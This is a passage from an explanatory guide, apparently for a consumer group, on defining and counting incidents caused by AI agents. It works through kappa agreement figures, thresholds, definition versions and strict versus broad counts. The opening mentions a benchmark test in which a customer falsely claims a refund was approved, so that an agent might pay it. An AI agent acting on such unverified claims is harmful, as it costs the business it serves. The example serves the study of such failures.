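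In another test from the benchmark mentioned above, a customer falsely claims that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund. If an agent believed this and paid the refund, the company would lose money but no customer would, so the answer would be "no". A retailer that wanted to track its own losses would need a different event clause.

The thresholds are still somewhat arbitrary. The woman's $40 loss on a train ticket doesn't count by itself, although the same loss to 100,000 travellers does. A company could also restore locked accounts after 71 hours to stay just under a threshold. The group can watch for this by publishing how many cases fall just below each threshold.

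### The second pilot

Ana and Ben next classify the 20 files the group set aside. Using the first 20 again would be a weaker test, because the group wrote the new rules to settle those cases and the readers already know the answers. For this calculation, "unclear" counts as "no".

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: yes | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Ana: no | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

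- Observed agreement: (8 + 9) / 20 = 0.85
- Chance that both say yes: 10/20 × 9/20 = 0.225
- Chance that both say no: 10/20 × 11/20 = 0.275
- Expected agreement: 0.225 + 0.275 = 0.50
- Kappa: (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

All three remaining disagreements concern customers who could log in but couldn't buy anything. Version 1.0 doesn't specify whether they have lost "access".

The improvement is probably real, but 20 files are too few to measure it well. The approximate 95% confidence interval is −0.23 to 0.63 for the first kappa and 0.39 to 1 for the second, so the two overlap. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had the same problem when it compared experts' ranking of security risks with a ranking based on incidents. Its kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the paper could not rule out chance agreement. With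 100 files and the same rate of agreement, the group's second interval would narrow to about 0.56 to 0.84.

### Why kappa misleads when incidents are rare

About half of the pilot files were incidents. In ordinary complaints the share would be much lower, and kappa then behaves oddly. Suppose the readers classify 100 ordinary files. They agree on 95 no and one yes, and split the other four evenly. Each reader says yes to three files, so the calculation is:

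- Observed agreement: (95 + 1) / 100 = 0.96
- Expected agreement: 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.942
- Kappa: (0.96 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942) ≈ 0.31

With an even mix of yes and no, 96% agreement would give a kappa of 0.92. Kappa is also unstable when incidents are rare. If both readers had said no to the one file they agreed was an incident, they would still agree on 96 files, but kappa would fall to about −0.02.

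*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of research on attacks against AI agents, provides a published example. On one yes-or-no question, its two coders agreed on 88.78% of 98 records, but kappa was only 0.28. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 84% agreement, which is possible only if roughly nine in ten answers were the same option.

The high percentage of agreement can also mislead. In the example with 100 files, five files got a yes from at least one reader, and the readers agreed on only one of those five. The group should therefore publish the whole table of answers, which shows separately how well the readers agree on incidents and on everything else.

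A pilot with many hard or positive cases has the opposite problem, because its kappa doesn't describe agreement on ordinary files. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of posts on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, makes this point about its own figures. Only 5.7% of all posts made the kind of strong claim under study, but the test sample contained a much larger share. The group's 0.70 is useful for comparing drafts on similar sets of files but does not predict agreement on next quarter's complaints.

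### Agreement in published studies

De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, ran the closest real equivalent of this pilot. Two researchers separately judged whether each of 100 AIID incidents had happened at work, and their answers agreed with a kappa of 0.79. They settled their differences and compared the agreed answers with a language model's, for a kappa of 0.66. They then studied the model's errors and added exclusion rules to its instructions, which raised the kappa to 0.85. But they retested the model on the same 100 incidents, so 0.85 probably overstates its agreement with people on the other 1,156.

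The table compares this result with those of other studies of AI incidents. The figures are kappas, except that *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* uses Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, for the two judgments listed here.

| Study | What the coders judged | Between people | Between a language model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues | Whether a record matches a question about driverless cars causing injury or damage | 0.56 | 0.69 |
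| Mengesha and colleagues | Whether a record matches a question about chatbots and self-harm | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | Whether an incident happened at work | 0.79 | 0.66, then 0.85 |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | How organisations and others responded | 0.76 | 0.84 and 0.88 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Several labels, including the type of risk and who suffered the harm | – | 0.92 |
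| *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | Type of harm to children; type of failure | 0.73; 0.67 | – |

The group's 0.70 is typical of agreement between people, but whether it is good enough depends on the convention. Popchanovska and colleagues use a scale that calls 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* uses a stricter one, under which values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions, so it treats its findings about types of failure as provisional. The stricter convention is better if a company could lose business because of the group's count.

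An average agreement score can hide a condition that readers don't understand. In the study by Popchanovska and colleagues, agreement on one of the 32 types of response was only 0.17, and the two annotators chose the same set of labels for only 81 of 300 records. The annotators saw the category names without their definitions, so these figures show how people understand the names, not how well the definitions work. The group should give readers the full text of the definition and calculate agreement for each condition.

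Definitions with several conditions most need testing, because disagreements about each condition add up. In the Moltbook study, two language models' answers agreed substantially on two of four judgments and moderately on the other two. When a rule combined all four into one answer, agreement fell to a kappa of 0.37.

Rewriting can improve agreement even when the judgment is very subjective. *HarmPot* (2024), which rated how likely social media posts were to lead to harm offline, raised agreement from 0.25 to 0.53 by merging overlapping categories and clarifying its guidelines. The researchers then stopped trying to raise agreement and decided to publish each annotator's labels. That suits a research dataset, but the consumer group needs one answer per file.

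Language models have become much more useful for this work. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), people labelling AI security incidents scored between 0.65 and 0.78 on an agreement index, while a language model scored about 0.55 when compared with them. In the 2026 studies, models often agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another. The tasks and measures differ, so the comparison is only a rough sign of progress.

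A model that agrees closely with people may still be wrong, since it may share their mistakes. Agreement between two related models is even weaker evidence that their answers are right. Allmendinger and colleagues used two Claude models, whose agreement with each other ranged from 0.66 to 0.92 depending on the label. The group could reasonably use a model as one of its two readers, as long as it also checks a sample of the files on which the model and the person agree.

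### Changing the definition without breaking the time series

The group will eventually want to change its definition, if only to settle what "access" means. It should therefore publish each count with the version number of the definition it used. If a language model does some of the reading, the version number should also identify the exact model and its instructions.

Version numbers can show whether an edit clarified the definition or changed it. Suppose the group adds this sentence: "A customer who can log in but cannot use the main service has lost access." It then applies the old and new texts to 100 past files, including some that the panel had to decide. If every answer stays the same, the new text is version 1.1. If any answer changes, it is version 2.0, even if the group considers the sentence a clarification.

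For a larger change, the group should recode a sample of cases under both versions. Suppose it counts 2,000 incidents in one year under version 2.0. It then lowers the access threshold from 72 hours to 24 in version 3.0 and counts 3,000 the next year, an apparent rise of 50%. Readers recode a random sample of 150 of the 3,000 and find that 100 would also have qualified under version 2.0.

Estimated count under version 2.0 = 3,000 × 100/150 = 2,000

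The new threshold therefore explains the whole apparent rise. The sample's margin of error is about 220 in either direction, so a real change of up to about 11% is still possible.

Sampling only the incidents works here because version 3.0 is broader in every respect, so any event that qualified under the old version still qualifies. If the group had also raised the money threshold from $100 to $200, some old incidents would no longer qualify, and readers would have to sample the rejected files too. The group should therefore keep those files.

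Recoding is much easier if readers record measurements as well as answers. Version 1.0 requires them to note the money lost and the hours of lost access, so anyone can later apply a 24-hour or a $200 threshold without rereading the files. This doesn't work for judgments such as whether the agent caused the loss. If the group changes the causal test, readers will have to apply both the old and new tests to the same new files for at least a few months, because companies may have deleted the logs for the old files.

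The group should also publish a strict count of cases marked "yes" and a broad count that adds those marked "unclear". Mengesha and colleagues do something similar when they search incident databases. Their lower estimate includes only records that fully match the question, and their upper estimate adds records that the language model could not classify on part of the question.

| | Yes | Unclear | Strict count | Broad count |
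|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 40 | 12 | 40 | 52 |
| Second quarter | 36 | 30 | 36 | 66 |

The strict count falls by 10% and the broad count rises by 27%, so the group can't tell whether incidents became more or less common. The evidence did get worse, perhaps because a company began deleting its chats sooner. If the group published only the strict count, that company would appear to have improved.
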